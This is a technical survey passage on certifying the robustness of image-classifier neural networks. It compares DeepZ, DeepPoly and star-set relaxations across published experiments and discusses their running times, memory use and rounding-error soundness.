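max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

For x and y between 0 and 1, the largest value is 1. The input of the ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so the chord gives

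y + ½(x − y) + ½ = ½(x + y) + ½,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1. DeepZ, DeepPoly and star sets all return 3/2, because an upper bound uses only the chord.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of x and y gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every input box. They consider a neighbourhood of a point with x = y, small enough that every ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on the line x = y. Inside it, they reduce the network to a single ReLU and a linear term without loosening the triangle bounds. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is the one above, whose bound is not exact.

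For functions of one variable, the triangle does better than DeepPoly. Baader and colleagues consider convex piecewise linear functions, written as a linear term plus one ReLU at each bend. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, so there are exponentially many ways to write the same function. The triangle gives exact bounds for all of them. If DeepPoly always uses the lower line 0, only one network of this kind gives exact bounds. So DeepPoly's bound can depend on how a network represents a function, even when the star's does not.

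The barrier applies to methods that relax the ReLU as a function of its single input z. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues instead relax the output as a function of all the variables that feed into z. For the maximum of x and y, this adds the constraints ReLU(x − y) ≤ x and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and the second gives the exact upper bound of 1. They proved that the triangle's upper bound on one neuron can exceed theirs by an amount proportional to the number of inputs.

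Relaxing several neurons together does not remove the barrier entirely. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show this for the tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. In their example, the outputs (u1, u2) of one layer can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set containing both reachable points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on the reachable outputs but 0 at the midpoint. A layer-by-layer convex method must therefore return a lower bound of 0 or less. Scaling the weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean.

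Exact results are still possible for restricted networks. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other. It proves that a relaxation based on sums of squares of polynomials is already exact at its second level of precision. The proof describes the joint region of two neurons that share an input. When that input is at either end of its range, each neuron's region is again the triangle.

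## What the experiments on image classifiers found

In published experiments on trained image classifiers, star sets certified from 0 to 50 more images out of 100 than DeepZ or DeepPoly did. The gain depended partly on the networks and images, and partly on whose version of DeepZ or DeepPoly the researchers ran.

### Certified radius and certified share

Some experiments report each image's certified radius. Others fix δ in advance and report the share of images that the method certifies at that size.

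The usual way to find a certified radius is bisection. The search starts from a lower value of δ that the method certifies and an upper value that it does not, then repeatedly narrows the interval between them.

1. Run the method at the midpoint.
2. If the method certifies the label there, make the midpoint the new lower value. Otherwise, make it the new upper value.
3. Stop when the two values differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and report the lower one.

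Each run halves the search interval, so a search that starts from 0 and 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.0001 takes nine runs. The reported value is always valid because the method certified the label at that size. It is the largest such value only if the method, after failing at one size, also fails at every larger size.

Star relaxations are nested as δ grows, so bisection finds the star's certified radius to within the tolerance. The input box for a smaller δ lies inside the box for a larger δ, and the star for the smaller δ lies inside the star for the larger one by the same layer-by-layer argument that shows the star lies inside the other methods' sets.

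DeepZ has no such guarantee, because its slope λ = u/(u − l) shifts as the interval widens. Consider a classifier with one input x between −δ and δ and the margin

m = 0.7 − 0.6x + 2·ReLU(x − 1).

A neuron that is always on can supply the term in x. The true margin is smallest at x = 1, where it equals 0.1, so the label is safe for every δ. When δ is above 1, the ReLU is unstable and DeepZ uses the lower line λ(x − 1), with λ = (δ − 1)/(2δ).

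| δ | λ | DeepZ's lower bound on m | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.083 | 0.013 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.167 | −0.033 | no |
| 1.9 | 0.237 | −0.014 | no |
| 2.25 | 0.278 | 0.044 | yes |
| 2.6 | 0.308 | 0.045 | yes |
| 3 | 0.333 | −0.167 | no |

DeepZ certifies every perturbation size δ below 1.25, none from 1.25 to 2, and every size from just above 2 to about 2.68. Bisection between 0 and 3 starts at 1.5, which DeepZ fails to certify, so it then tests only smaller sizes. It ends at 1.25, less than half of the largest size that DeepZ can certify. The star set's lower bound is exactly 0.1 at every δ above 1.

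DeepPoly's lower line can switch between 0 and z. In the first hidden layer the choice is the same at every δ, because the middle of a neuron's interval is always the neuron's value on the original image. In later layers the middle can move as δ grows, so a neuron can switch lines and the bound on the margin can improve. Bisection can therefore understate the radius of DeepZ or DeepPoly but not that of a star set, which biases comparisons of radii towards star sets. It is unclear how often this happens on trained networks.

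A small gap in certified radii can produce a large gap in certified shares when many radii are close to δ. Suppose that one method's radii are 10% larger than another's on every image, and that δ is 0.01. If the weaker method's radii are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, it certifies 50% of the images and the stronger method certifies about 55%. If they are spread evenly between 0.009 and 0.011, the weaker method still certifies 50%, but the stronger one certifies about 95%.

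The share of images a method certifies also depends on whether it is calculated over all test images, the correctly classified ones, or only those that some method can certify. Certified radii vary by image, so researchers usually average them. For example, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives CROWN's mean certified radius over ten random images per network.

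### Certified radii on five MNIST networks

In their 2019 paper on star sets, Tran and colleagues searched for certified radii on five fully connected MNIST networks with 98% accuracy, allowing every pixel to change by up to δ.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Star | Star's gain over DeepZ | Star's gain over DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | 4% | 4% |
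| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | 16% | 6% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | 24% | 6% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0% | 0% |

The star's lead over DeepPoly is only 4% to 6%, even on networks with several layers. Its lead over DeepZ is larger, but DeepPoly achieves most of the same gain. On the 1,000-neuron network, switching from DeepZ to DeepPoly adds 0.0012 to the radius, and switching from DeepPoly to the star adds another 0.0005. The methods tie on networks with one hidden layer, where they all start from the same pre-activation bounds.

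These differences are small in actual images. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, the star's radius of 0.0101 corresponds to 2.6 of the 255 grey levels in a digital image, and DeepPoly's 0.0095 corresponds to 2.4, so both methods certify changes of up to two whole grey levels. The star and DeepPoly certify the same number of whole levels on all five networks. DeepZ matches them except on the 1,000-neuron network, where it certifies one level fewer.

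On the 140-neuron network, the exact star method proved the label safe at δ = 0.0058 and ran out of memory above that, so the true radius is at least 0.0058. The over-approximate star therefore reaches at most 83% of the true radius, and DeepZ and DeepPoly at most 79%. On this network, the over-approximate star's gap to the true radius is much larger than its improvement over DeepZ and DeepPoly. The exact method reached its one-hour limit on the other four networks.

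The gains in the table come from a single image of the digit 1, and the percentages could be quite different for other digits. But the star set's gain of 4% to 24% over DeepZ on the multi-layer networks is broadly consistent with the 5% to 43% that Salman and colleagues found on MNIST, using their own software and ten images per network.

The search had a tolerance of 0.0001, so each radius could be up to 0.0001 higher than reported. On the 140-neuron network, the star set leads by only 0.0002, so its real gain could be anywhere from about 2% to 6.5%. On the networks with one hidden layer, the tolerance is 3% to 4% of the radius, so a difference of that size would look like a tie.

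Tran and colleagues also ran their own versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly, which they wrote into their tool NNV so that they could plot all the methods' reachable sets side by side. Their DeepPoly solved LPs to find each neuron's range, whereas the original uses back-substitution. In their 2020 paper on NNV, they describe a version that stores DeepPoly's region as a star set and estimates the ranges by "back-tracking". If each unstable neuron has one lower and one upper line, an LP over those lines gives the same bound as back-substitution. Using LPs should therefore affect the running time but not the radius, provided the program is correct and picks the same lower lines as the original.

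The networks in this experiment are also unusual in having a single output, a number expected to lie between 0 and 9, instead of ten class scores. The label is presumably the nearest whole number, so a method would have to prove that the output for the picture of a 1 stays between 0.5 and 1.5. That requires lower and upper bounds on one neuron instead of bounds on nine margins, so the size of the star set's lead may be different on ordinary classifiers.

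The misprinted chord constraint in the 2019 algorithm does not seem to have affected these results. A program with that error would often certify much larger radii than the other methods, but the star method's radii here are equal to or slightly above DeepPoly's. On the 140-neuron network, the exact method also confirms that the label does not change within the star method's radius.

### Convolutional networks under a brightening attack

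The paper that introduced ImageStars reports a much larger advantage. Tran and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network on MNIST, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. For each network they took 100 correctly classified images and altered them with a "brightening attack", which in this experiment darkens pixels.

The attack changes every pixel whose brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, is at least a threshold d, replacing its value x with any value between 0 and δx. In this experiment, δ is therefore a fraction of the pixel's own brightness. With d = 250 and δ = 0.01, for example, a white pixel ends up between 0 and 2.55. The resulting set doesn't include the original image, only versions of it whose brightest pixels have turned almost black.

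Lowering d selects more of the 784 pixels, on average 15 per image at d = 250, 21 at d = 245 and 25 at d = 240. Only the selected pixels can vary, each by less than four grey levels even at the largest δ. The table gives the results for d = 240. The DeepPoly columns refer to the version in NNV, and the times cover all 100 images.

| Network | δ | DeepPoly (NNV) | Star | DeepPoly time | Star time |
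|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 72% | 73% | 18 s | 26 s |
| Small | 0.01 | 67% | 72% | 34 s | 64 s |
| Small | 0.015 | 65% | 71% | 54 s | 119 s |
| Medium | 0.005 | 69% | 90% | 302 s | 103 s |
| Medium | 0.01 | 49% | 89% | 1,451 s | 705 s |
| Medium | 0.015 | 38% | 88% | 3,148 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | 0.005 | 81% | 99% | 1,872 s | 123 s |
| Large | 0.01 | out of memory | 99% | – | 477 s |
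| Large | 0.015 | out of memory | 99% | – | 1,523 s |

On the small network, the star method certifies at most six more images than DeepPoly at this threshold. On the medium network, the gap reaches 50 images, with 88 certified by the star method and 38 by DeepPoly. Tran and colleagues say the gap grows because DeepPoly's errors accumulate as the network or the input set gets larger.

The share of images that the star method certifies hardly changes with δ on any of the three networks. On the medium network, ten of the twelve images it fails to certify at δ = 0.015 are also uncertified at 0.005. The network probably misclassifies some of these images once their bright pixels are completely black, and the input set includes that version at every δ. No sound method can certify such an image. The published shares do not separate these images from safe images that the star method can't certify.

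The certified shares can also rise when the attack selects more pixels. On the large network at δ = 0.005, NNV's DeepPoly certified 90% of the images at d = 250 and 91% at d = 245. Lowering the threshold d forces additional pixels to turn dark, which moves the set of images the attack can produce without enlarging it.

A 50-point gap is hard to reconcile with other experiments. Salman and colleagues compared the star with DeepZ, which usually certifies fewer images than DeepPoly, and found gaps of about ten percentage points at most. They used small fully connected networks, so the gap could be larger on a deeper convolutional network. The clustering of radii around δ could also inflate the gap. But the running times suggest that NNV's implementation of DeepPoly also has a problem. DeepPoly's main advantage is that it avoids LPs, yet NNV's version was slower than the star on every setting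 of the medium and large networks and ran out of memory on four of the large network's nine settings.

### The original DeepZ against its re-implementation

There is direct evidence that the choice of program matters for DeepZ. Tran and colleagues report that the zonotope method in NNV certified no images on any of the three MNIST networks. It was also slow, taking 93 seconds to compute the small network's output ranges for one image of a 0 (d = 250, δ = 0.05), compared with 0.74 seconds for the star method and 0.3 seconds for NNV's DeepPoly. Tran and colleagues attribute both problems to the many new variables that the zonotope method introduces.

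That explanation does not fit the 2018 evaluation. The original DeepZ also added new variables, but it took only about five seconds per image on an MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons.

The appendix of the ImageStar paper includes a comparison with ERAN, the original program by the developers of DeepZ and DeepPoly. The test network, taken from ERAN's collection, classifies CIFAR-10 images and has four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers. Without the attack, it classified only 48 of the 100 test images correctly, so the certified counts are out of 48. The attack lets every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ rise to any value up to 1, and the input set includes the original image.

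| δ | DeepZ (ERAN) | Star | DeepZ time | Star time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 48 | 48 | 115 s | 78 s |
| 0.008 | 46 | 47 | 122 s | 155 s |
| 0.01 | 46 | 47 | 123 s | 154 s |
| 0.012 | 44 | 46 | 130 s | 454 s |
| 0.015 | 44 | 46 | 129 s | 468 s |

At the largest δ, the original DeepZ certified 44 images and the star-set method certified 46. DeepZ was faster at every δ except the smallest, and its running time stayed almost constant while the star-set method's grew sixfold.

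The two experiments use different networks, images and attacks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the program. The CIFAR-10 sets may simply be easier, since few pixels in a photograph are within 0.015 of full brightness. The CIFAR-10 network has max-pooling layers, so max pooling alone cannot explain the failure on MNIST. The triangle's advantage over the parallelogram is also unlikely to explain a drop from nearly every image to none when only about 25 pixels vary slightly. The zero most plausibly reflects NNV's zonotope code more than DeepZ itself.

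This makes the DeepPoly results in the same paper less reliable, because NNV's DeepPoly is also a re-implementation. The direction of the gap agrees with the theory, but its size is uncertain. Running ERAN's DeepZ and DeepPoly on the three MNIST networks with the same input sets would show how large it is.

### Large networks and very small input sets

Tran and colleagues also tested two networks built for full-size photographs, VGG16 and VGG19. They used DeepFool, a standard attack, to produce a misclassified version of each of 20 photographs of bell peppers. Each input set is a short piece of the straight line from a photograph to its misclassified version. It starts 96%, 97% or 98% of the way along the line and covers one or two ten-millionths of the line's length.

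The star and NNV's DeepPoly certified the same share of images in all 12 settings, 85% on VGG16 and 95% or 100% on VGG19. Their running times were also nearly equal, at around 320 seconds, in all but two settings. The star was faster in those two, taking 339 seconds to DeepPoly's 885 where the gap was larger.

The equal shares do not mean that the two methods are equally tight on large networks. Very few neurons switch on or off on such a short segment, and both methods treat all the others exactly. Tests on a single photograph support this explanation. On VGG16, the exact star method took about 64 seconds and the over-approximate one took 60, so the exact method can have split few sets, if any. The running times differed more on VGG19, where in one setting the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the over-approximate one took 197.

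On VGG19, the exact method also found a real counterexample at 98% of the attack, an image that the network classifies as a strawberry. The over-approximate star could only return "unknown" in that case.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects these methods more than any other factor, and that it gets too little attention in published comparisons. A certificate for VGG19 over a segment this short is therefore much weaker than a certificate for an MNIST network over a box in which every pixel can vary.

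### Sigmoid and tanh networks

The clearest test of star sets against the original DeepPoly uses networks without ReLUs. *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues, 2023) extended star sets to the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions and compared them with DeepPoly as run in ERAN.

A star set can bound such a function with more lines than DeepPoly's two. If the input interval does not contain zero, the curve bends in only one direction, and Choi and colleagues bound it with the chord on one side and two tangents on the other. If the interval contains zero, they use two lower and two upper lines.

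Take tanh on the interval from −1 to 1. DeepPoly's lines are

0.42z − 0.34 ≤ y ≤ 0.42z + 0.34,

which enclose an area of 1.37. The star adds

0.85z − 0.09 ≤ y ≤ 0.85z + 0.09,

and the area shrinks to 0.28, about a fifth. For a ReLU, the star's extra line at most halves the area of DeepPoly's region, so extra lines have more to offer for S-shaped functions. In a small tanh network that Choi and colleagues work through by hand, the four lines narrow the range of one output from ±0.21 to ±0.15, while the range of the other stays at ±0.43.

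Using more lines normally means solving LPs for every neuron, which is slow. Choi and colleagues therefore introduced a hybrid called the relaxed star, or RStar. Like DeepPoly, it finds each neuron's lower and upper bounds, l and u, by back-substitution through two lines, but it can keep more lines in a star set for the final check. They tested several combinations.

| Method | Lines per neuron | Source of l and u |
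|---|---|---|
| Star | up to 4 | LPs |
| RStar4 | up to 4 | back-substitution |
| AbsDom LP | 2 | LPs |
| RStar2 | 2 | back-substitution |
| RStar0 | none, only an output interval | back-substitution |
| DeepPoly (ERAN) | 2 | back-substitution |

The experiments used small, medium and big fully connected networks trained for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 200 to 1,600 hidden neurons, and 100 images were tested on each. The MNIST networks were at least 94.9% accurate, but the CIFAR-10 networks reached at most 43.67%.

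RStar4 certified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly, with the largest gains on the bigger networks. The full star finished only on the small networks, which have two hidden layers. There it certified the most images, up to 17% more than RStar4 for MNIST and up to 1% more for CIFAR-10. On the other networks it exceeded the limit of five hours per 100 images.

AbsDom LP and RStar2 both use two lines per neuron, and they certified almost the same number of images. On MNIST they differed by at most one image, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a different LP solver. Replacing back-substitution with LPs therefore made almost no difference with two lines per neuron, as expected, because both calculations find the same optimum over the same constraints. This means the extra lines account for most of RStar4's gain.

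Solving LPs for the hidden neurons helps only when those neurons have extra lines. This benefit accounts for the full star's lead of up to 17% over RStar4, and it would probably be larger on deeper networks. Salman and colleagues found that tighter hidden bounds provided most of the star's gain on a nine-layer ReLU network.

The 40% figure probably overstates the gain on typical images, because Choi and colleagues drew the 100 test images at random from those that the network classified correctly and that at least one of the methods could certify at δ = 0.01. Suppose that, among 100 correctly classified images, DeepPoly certifies 30, RStar4 certifies those 30 and 20 more, and no method certifies the other 50. Only the 50 certified images would be eligible for the test set, and DeepPoly would certify 60% of them and RStar4 all of them. The experiment would then show a gap of 40 percentage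 points, although the gap among all correctly classified images is 20 points.

DeepPoly certified fewer images than RStar0 on the medium CIFAR-10 tanh network at δ = 0.008, and on the big one at three of the six values of δ tested. This should not happen, since RStar0 keeps only the output intervals, and Choi and colleagues suspect a bug in DeepPoly. If they are right, part of the star's advantage on those networks comes from the bug. They also assume that DeepPoly compares separate intervals for the class scores, but the published version bounds each margin directly.

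RStar4 was slower than DeepPoly but far faster than the full star. On the small MNIST tanh network at δ = 0.01, DeepPoly took 7 seconds for the 100 images, RStar4 took 26 seconds and the full star took 1,960 seconds.

### Comparisons from 2026

The newest direct comparison between a star set and DeepPoly ended in a tie. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the latest version of NNV, compared the tool with MathWorks's commercial verification library for MATLAB. MathWorks describes the library's algorithm as CROWN and treats it as equivalent to DeepPoly, so this comparison, unlike earlier ones, did not rely on NNV's own implementation of DeepPoly.

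The test used 25 images and an eight-layer residual network (one in which some connections skip layers) for MNIST. Both programs certified every image at all four perturbation sizes.

| δ | DeepPoly (MathWorks) | Relaxed star (NNV3) | DeepPoly time | Star time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 10.3 s | 6.1 s |
| 2/255 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 10.3 s | 8.8 s |
| 4/255 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 10.3 s | 13.9 s |
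| 8/255 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 10.4 s | 34.9 s |

The largest perturbation size, 8/255, is about 0.031, three times the largest radius in the 2019 experiment. Both methods handled it easily, so the test was too easy to rank them by precision. Larger perturbations or a search for each image's radius might have shown a difference. NNV3 used a relaxed variant of the star that skips LPs for some neurons, which gives up some precision for speed. The containment proof does not cover this variant, so either method could have been more precise on a harder test.

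The paper's other comparisons do not involve DeepPoly. The MathWorks function that runs it only checks whether a label stays the same, so for other properties Tumlin and colleagues had to use the library's interval bounds. Neither tool proved any of the 30 properties in OVAL21, a benchmark of convolutional networks, so its certification results do not measure the difference in tightness between the methods. The over-approximate star found ten counterexamples, left 14 cases undecided and reached the 15-minute limit on six.

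In an annual competition, developers submit their own tools and the organisers run them all, which avoids the problem of researchers re-implementing rival tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. The competition counts verdicts at fixed perturbation sizes. A tool earns ten points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, and the organisers scale the scores so that each benchmark has equal weight.

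Of the 13 tools, α,β-CROWN came first, PyRAT third and NNV fifth. This ranking does not compare the relaxations themselves, because the tools are complete verification programs. PyRAT uses zonotopes as one of several methods. α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, which has a looser relaxation than the star, but it adjusts the slopes of its lower lines by gradient ascent and splits unstable neurons into separate cases. Its rank also depends on how efficiently it uses a graphics processor, and some of the benchmarks involve networks that do not classify images.

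## Choosing a method by time, memory and numerical safety

Star sets usually gave the largest certified radii in these experiments, but they were slower than well-engineered versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly on all except the easiest input sets. Whether the larger radius is worth the extra time depends on the network and, even more, on the input set. A program that ignores rounding errors can certify that the label is constant over an input set when it is not.

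### Where the time goes

The three methods differ mainly in how they find the pre-activation bounds l and u.

| Step | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Star set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine layer | Multiply the coefficients of every noise symbol | Store the weights | Multiply every basis vector |
| Bounds of one neuron | One sum of absolute values | Back-substitution to the pixels | Up to two LPs |
| Unstable ReLU | One new noise symbol | Two lines | One new variable, one basis vector, three constraints |

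If an MNIST network has five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, with 200 unstable in each, DeepZ starts with 784 noise symbols and has 1,584 by the fifth layer, so its affine steps need about 5 billion multiplications. DeepPoly substitutes back from each layer through all the earlier ones, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper, which takes about 18 billion multiplications. A current processor can do either in a few seconds or less.

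The star set needs the same multiplications as DeepZ, plus the LPs. The first layer needs no LPs because the input set is still a box. The other four layers have 4,000 neurons in total and need up to 8,000 LPs, each with between 984 and 1,584 variables. At 0.01 seconds per LP, which is optimistic at this size, 8,000 LPs take 80 seconds.

These counts are only a rough guide to DeepZ and DeepPoly, because DeepPoly was the faster of the two on fully connected networks in 2019. But they explain why a larger δ slows DeepZ more than DeepPoly, which stores two lines for every neuron, stable or not.

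DeepZ runs faster on convolutional layers than on fully connected ones because most convolutional weights are zero. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ took at most 22 seconds per image on a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 neurons, and at most 2 seconds on a convolutional one with 3,604. The convolutional network ran on a different machine with more cores, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

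Solving LPs takes most of the star method's running time on image networks too. Tran and colleagues timed each type of layer in VGG19 and found that the ReLU and max-pooling layers took nearly all the time, while the convolutional and fully connected layers took very little. Their ten-hour estimate for a 224 × 224 × 32 layer roughly corresponds to solving two LPs for each of its 1.6 million values.

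### Memory and the size of the input set

A star set or zonotope stores one number per neuron per variable. In an early VGG19 layer with 224 × 224 × 64 values, one generator image takes 25.7 MB in double precision. Tran and colleagues therefore estimate that 100 unstable neurons in the first ReLU layer would add about 2.4 GB.

That estimate leaves out the generators for the input pixels. If all 150,528 pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour image can vary independently, the star has 150,528 generators before the first ReLU. Storing them for the same layer would take 3.9 terabytes. For a layer of 10,000 neurons in an MNIST network, the 784 pixel generators take 63 MB.

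DeepPoly has a different memory problem. Back-substitution from a layer of 3.2 million neurons needs a row of coefficients for each neuron, and each row can have millions of entries. Processing the neurons in batches reduces memory use but takes more time.

This is why the size of the input set usually matters more than the size of the network. Varying more pixels adds variables from the start, and widening their ranges leaves more neurons unstable, which adds further variables and makes every later LP larger. The chords also get higher, which loosens the bounds l and u and makes still more neurons look unstable. A larger network has more neurons, but the stable ones add no variables or error.

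In their paper on the verification tool StarV, Tran and colleagues certified VGG16 on one photograph of corn, allowing between 200 and 3,000 pixel values to vary. They compared their sparse ImageStar with several other tools, including nnenum, which also uses star sets. The tests ran on a machine with 126 GB of memory and had a 12-hour time limit.

| Pixels varied | Variables in the final star | Sparse ImageStar | nnenum |
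|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 643 s | 744 s |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 s | 1,355 s |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 s | over 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 s | out of memory |

The sparse method took 12 times as long on the same network when the number of pixels increased 15-fold. Ordinary ImageStars, NNV and DeepPoly ran out of memory in all four tests.

These certificates cover changes of only 0.001/255 per pixel, a thousandth of one grey level, so the original photograph is the only image in the set whose pixels are all whole grey levels. The experiment shows that the method can handle a network of this size, but it gives little evidence of how robust the network is to visible changes.

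### Making star sets cheaper

The simplest way to save time with star sets is a zonotope pre-filter, which researchers added in 2021. The program keeps a zonotope around each star and, as DeepZ does, computes rough bounds L and U on each neuron's input from the zonotope's coefficients. If L ≥ 0 or U ≤ 0, the neuron is stable, so the program solves LPs only for the remaining neurons.

The pre-filter doesn't loosen the bounds, because the star treats a stable neuron exactly no matter how the program identifies it, and the other neurons still get exact bounds. In the network with five hidden layers, a filter that identified every stable neuron would reduce the number of LPs from 8,000 to 1,600 and the time from 80 seconds to 16.

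A zonotope is also a better filter than the separate range of each variable. At δ = 1 it proves that the neuron g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3) is always off, which the separate ranges cannot prove. It can still miss stable neurons. For example, only an LP shows that a neuron with input h1 + h2 is always on.

Relaxed reachability also skips some of the remaining LPs. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* for networks that label every pixel of an image. The user chooses the percentage of LPs to solve, and the method keeps the rough bounds for the other neurons. In NNV, the relaxation factor controls this. VeriVITAL, the group that maintains NNV, says in its tutorial *Semantic Segmentation* that 0 is the most precise value and 1 the fastest.

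The result is still sound with rough bounds, because they only make the triangles larger. With bounds from a zonotope, the relaxed star is at least as tight as DeepZ, but not necessarily as tight as DeepPoly.

The intermediate method of Salman and colleagues, which solved LPs only for the margins, corresponds to a relaxation factor of 1. It certified a smaller radius than solving all the LPs did, by 23% on the nine-layer MNIST network, 14% on the normally trained small convolutional MNIST network and 7% on the CIFAR-10 version of that network. On the MNIST network trained for certifiability, the radius was no smaller.

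A factor between 0 and 1 should lose less than this. The ReLU layers' share of the running time limits how much time can be saved. If they take 90%, skipping half of their LPs saves at most 45% of the total, and may save less because looser bounds leave more neurons unstable in later layers. Tran, Pal and colleagues report large savings for networks whose running time the ReLU layers dominate, including classifiers. They also recommend average pooling, which needs no LPs.

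Sparse storage reduces memory without changing the bounds. When one pixel varies, its generator image is zero almost everywhere. After a 3 × 3 convolution with 64 filters, the pixel affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million values in the layer. A sparse format stores only those values and their positions. The saving shrinks with depth because each convolution spreads the pixel's effect over a larger area.

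On VGG16 with 20 varying pixels, the sparse method of Tran and colleagues used up to 38.91 MB of memory, compared with 0.59 GB for the ordinary ImageStar. They report an 18-fold reduction, but the ratio of these two figures is about 15.

The sparse version can be slower on networks that would have fitted in memory anyway. In a test of both versions on the three MNIST networks from the brightening-attack experiment, the certified shares were identical in all 27 settings. On the large network, the faster of two sparse formats took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as the ordinary version. The gap was widest for the smallest input sets, and on the medium network the sparse version was faster for the largest set.

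The choice of software affected speed more than the storage format did. StarV's ordinary ImageStar was up to 6.9 times faster than NNV's on the large network, although both programs implement the same method and certified the same share of images.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with about 16 significant digits and round after every operation. Consider a network that computes

m = 0.5 − [(10^17 + x) − 10^17], with x between 0 and 1.

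In exact arithmetic the bracket equals x, so m can be as low as −0.5. In double precision, 10^17 + x rounds to 10^17, so the bracket is 0 and m is always 0.5. A verifier that calculates in this order would certify the label, but a device that adds the terms in a different order would get the true value of m, and the label could change.

Such weights do not occur in ordinary networks, but an attacker could put them there. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks whose true robustness differed radically from the result of a leading exact verifier, and used the same technique to hide a backdoor from it. Very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

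Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ordinary trained networks are also vulnerable to floating-point error. They found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier, and they constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. Completeness in exact arithmetic therefore does not protect a verifier from rounding errors.

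DeepZ (Singh et al.) accounts for floating-point rounding error by storing an interval for every coefficient. After each operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, then widens the interval further because the order of floating-point additions affects the result. For a neuron with l = −2 and u = 1, for example, the slope λ is 1/3, which has no exact binary representation, so DeepZ stores the nearest representable number on either side and carries both forward. This doubles the memory needed for coefficients but keeps the final bound valid.

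Star sets have another weakness, because LP solvers return approximate answers, typically accepting constraint violations of 10^-7 to 10^-6 by default. The minimum that a solver reports can therefore be slightly too high, and the maximum slightly too low. If u is too low, the chord cuts off outputs that the neuron can produce. If l comes out as 0 when it is really −10^-7, the program treats an unstable neuron as always on. Later layers with large weights can magnify these small errors.

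Solvers can also fail outright, and Choi and colleagues switched to a second solver when this happened. A false report that an LP has no solution would be worse, because the program would treat the star as empty and certify the label.

LP duality offers a cheap repair. Suppose the LP minimises w·α under the constraints Cα ≤ d, and each variable αi has a known range [ai, bi]. For any list q of non-negative multipliers, every point of the star satisfies

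w·α ≥ w·α + q·(Cα − d) = r·α − q·d, with r = w + Cᵀq,

because Cα − d is never positive. Replacing each variable with whichever end of its range gives the smaller value leads to

w·α ≥ −q·d + Σ min(ri·ai, ri·bi).

This bound holds for every non-negative q, so multipliers that are not exactly optimal make it looser but still valid. A program can take the solver's multipliers, set any negative ones to zero, and evaluate the last line with downward rounding.

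In the toy classifier, the best multiplier for h3 ≥ x1 is ½. If the solver returned 0.499 and left the other multipliers unchanged, the proof would give

m ≥ 1 − 2δ − x1 + 0.499x1 ≥ 1 − 2.501δ.

The certified radius would fall from 0.4 to 0.3998. The program must also apply the same repair to l and u in the hidden layers and round the chord upwards, or the constraints themselves may exclude real outputs.

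Rational certificates and formalisations such as *TorchLean* let a separate program check the finished proof, but a checked proof applies only to the arithmetic it models. A proof over the real numbers does not cover a network that runs in single precision on a graphics processor unless it also bounds the rounding errors.

If a program has none of these safeguards, users can guard against ordinary rounding errors by requiring a margin well above zero, such as 0.001, before accepting a certificate. This does not protect against weights that someone has chosen to exploit those errors.

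### Which method to try first

The time available per image often determines which method to use. *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen et al., 2025) describes how the annual verification competition sets a time limit for each combination of network, image and perturbation size, after which the organisers stop the tool. At the speeds measured in 2018 and 2019 on the MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, running all 10,000 test images at δ = 0.1 would take 14 hours with DeepZ and almost six days with DeepPoly.

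1. **Run an attack.** If it finds an adversarial example, no method can certify the image, and the search is over.
2. **Estimate the memory.** Multiply the number of values in the largest layer by the number of varying pixels, then by eight bytes. If the result exceeds the available memory, ordinary star sets and zonotopes are out of reach, which leaves sparse ImageStars or DeepPoly in batches.
3. **Run DeepZ or DeepPoly.** DeepPoly is the better first choice for fully connected networks, and DeepZ for convolutional ones, especially those trained for certifiability. If the first method fails, the other is worth running because neither is always tighter.
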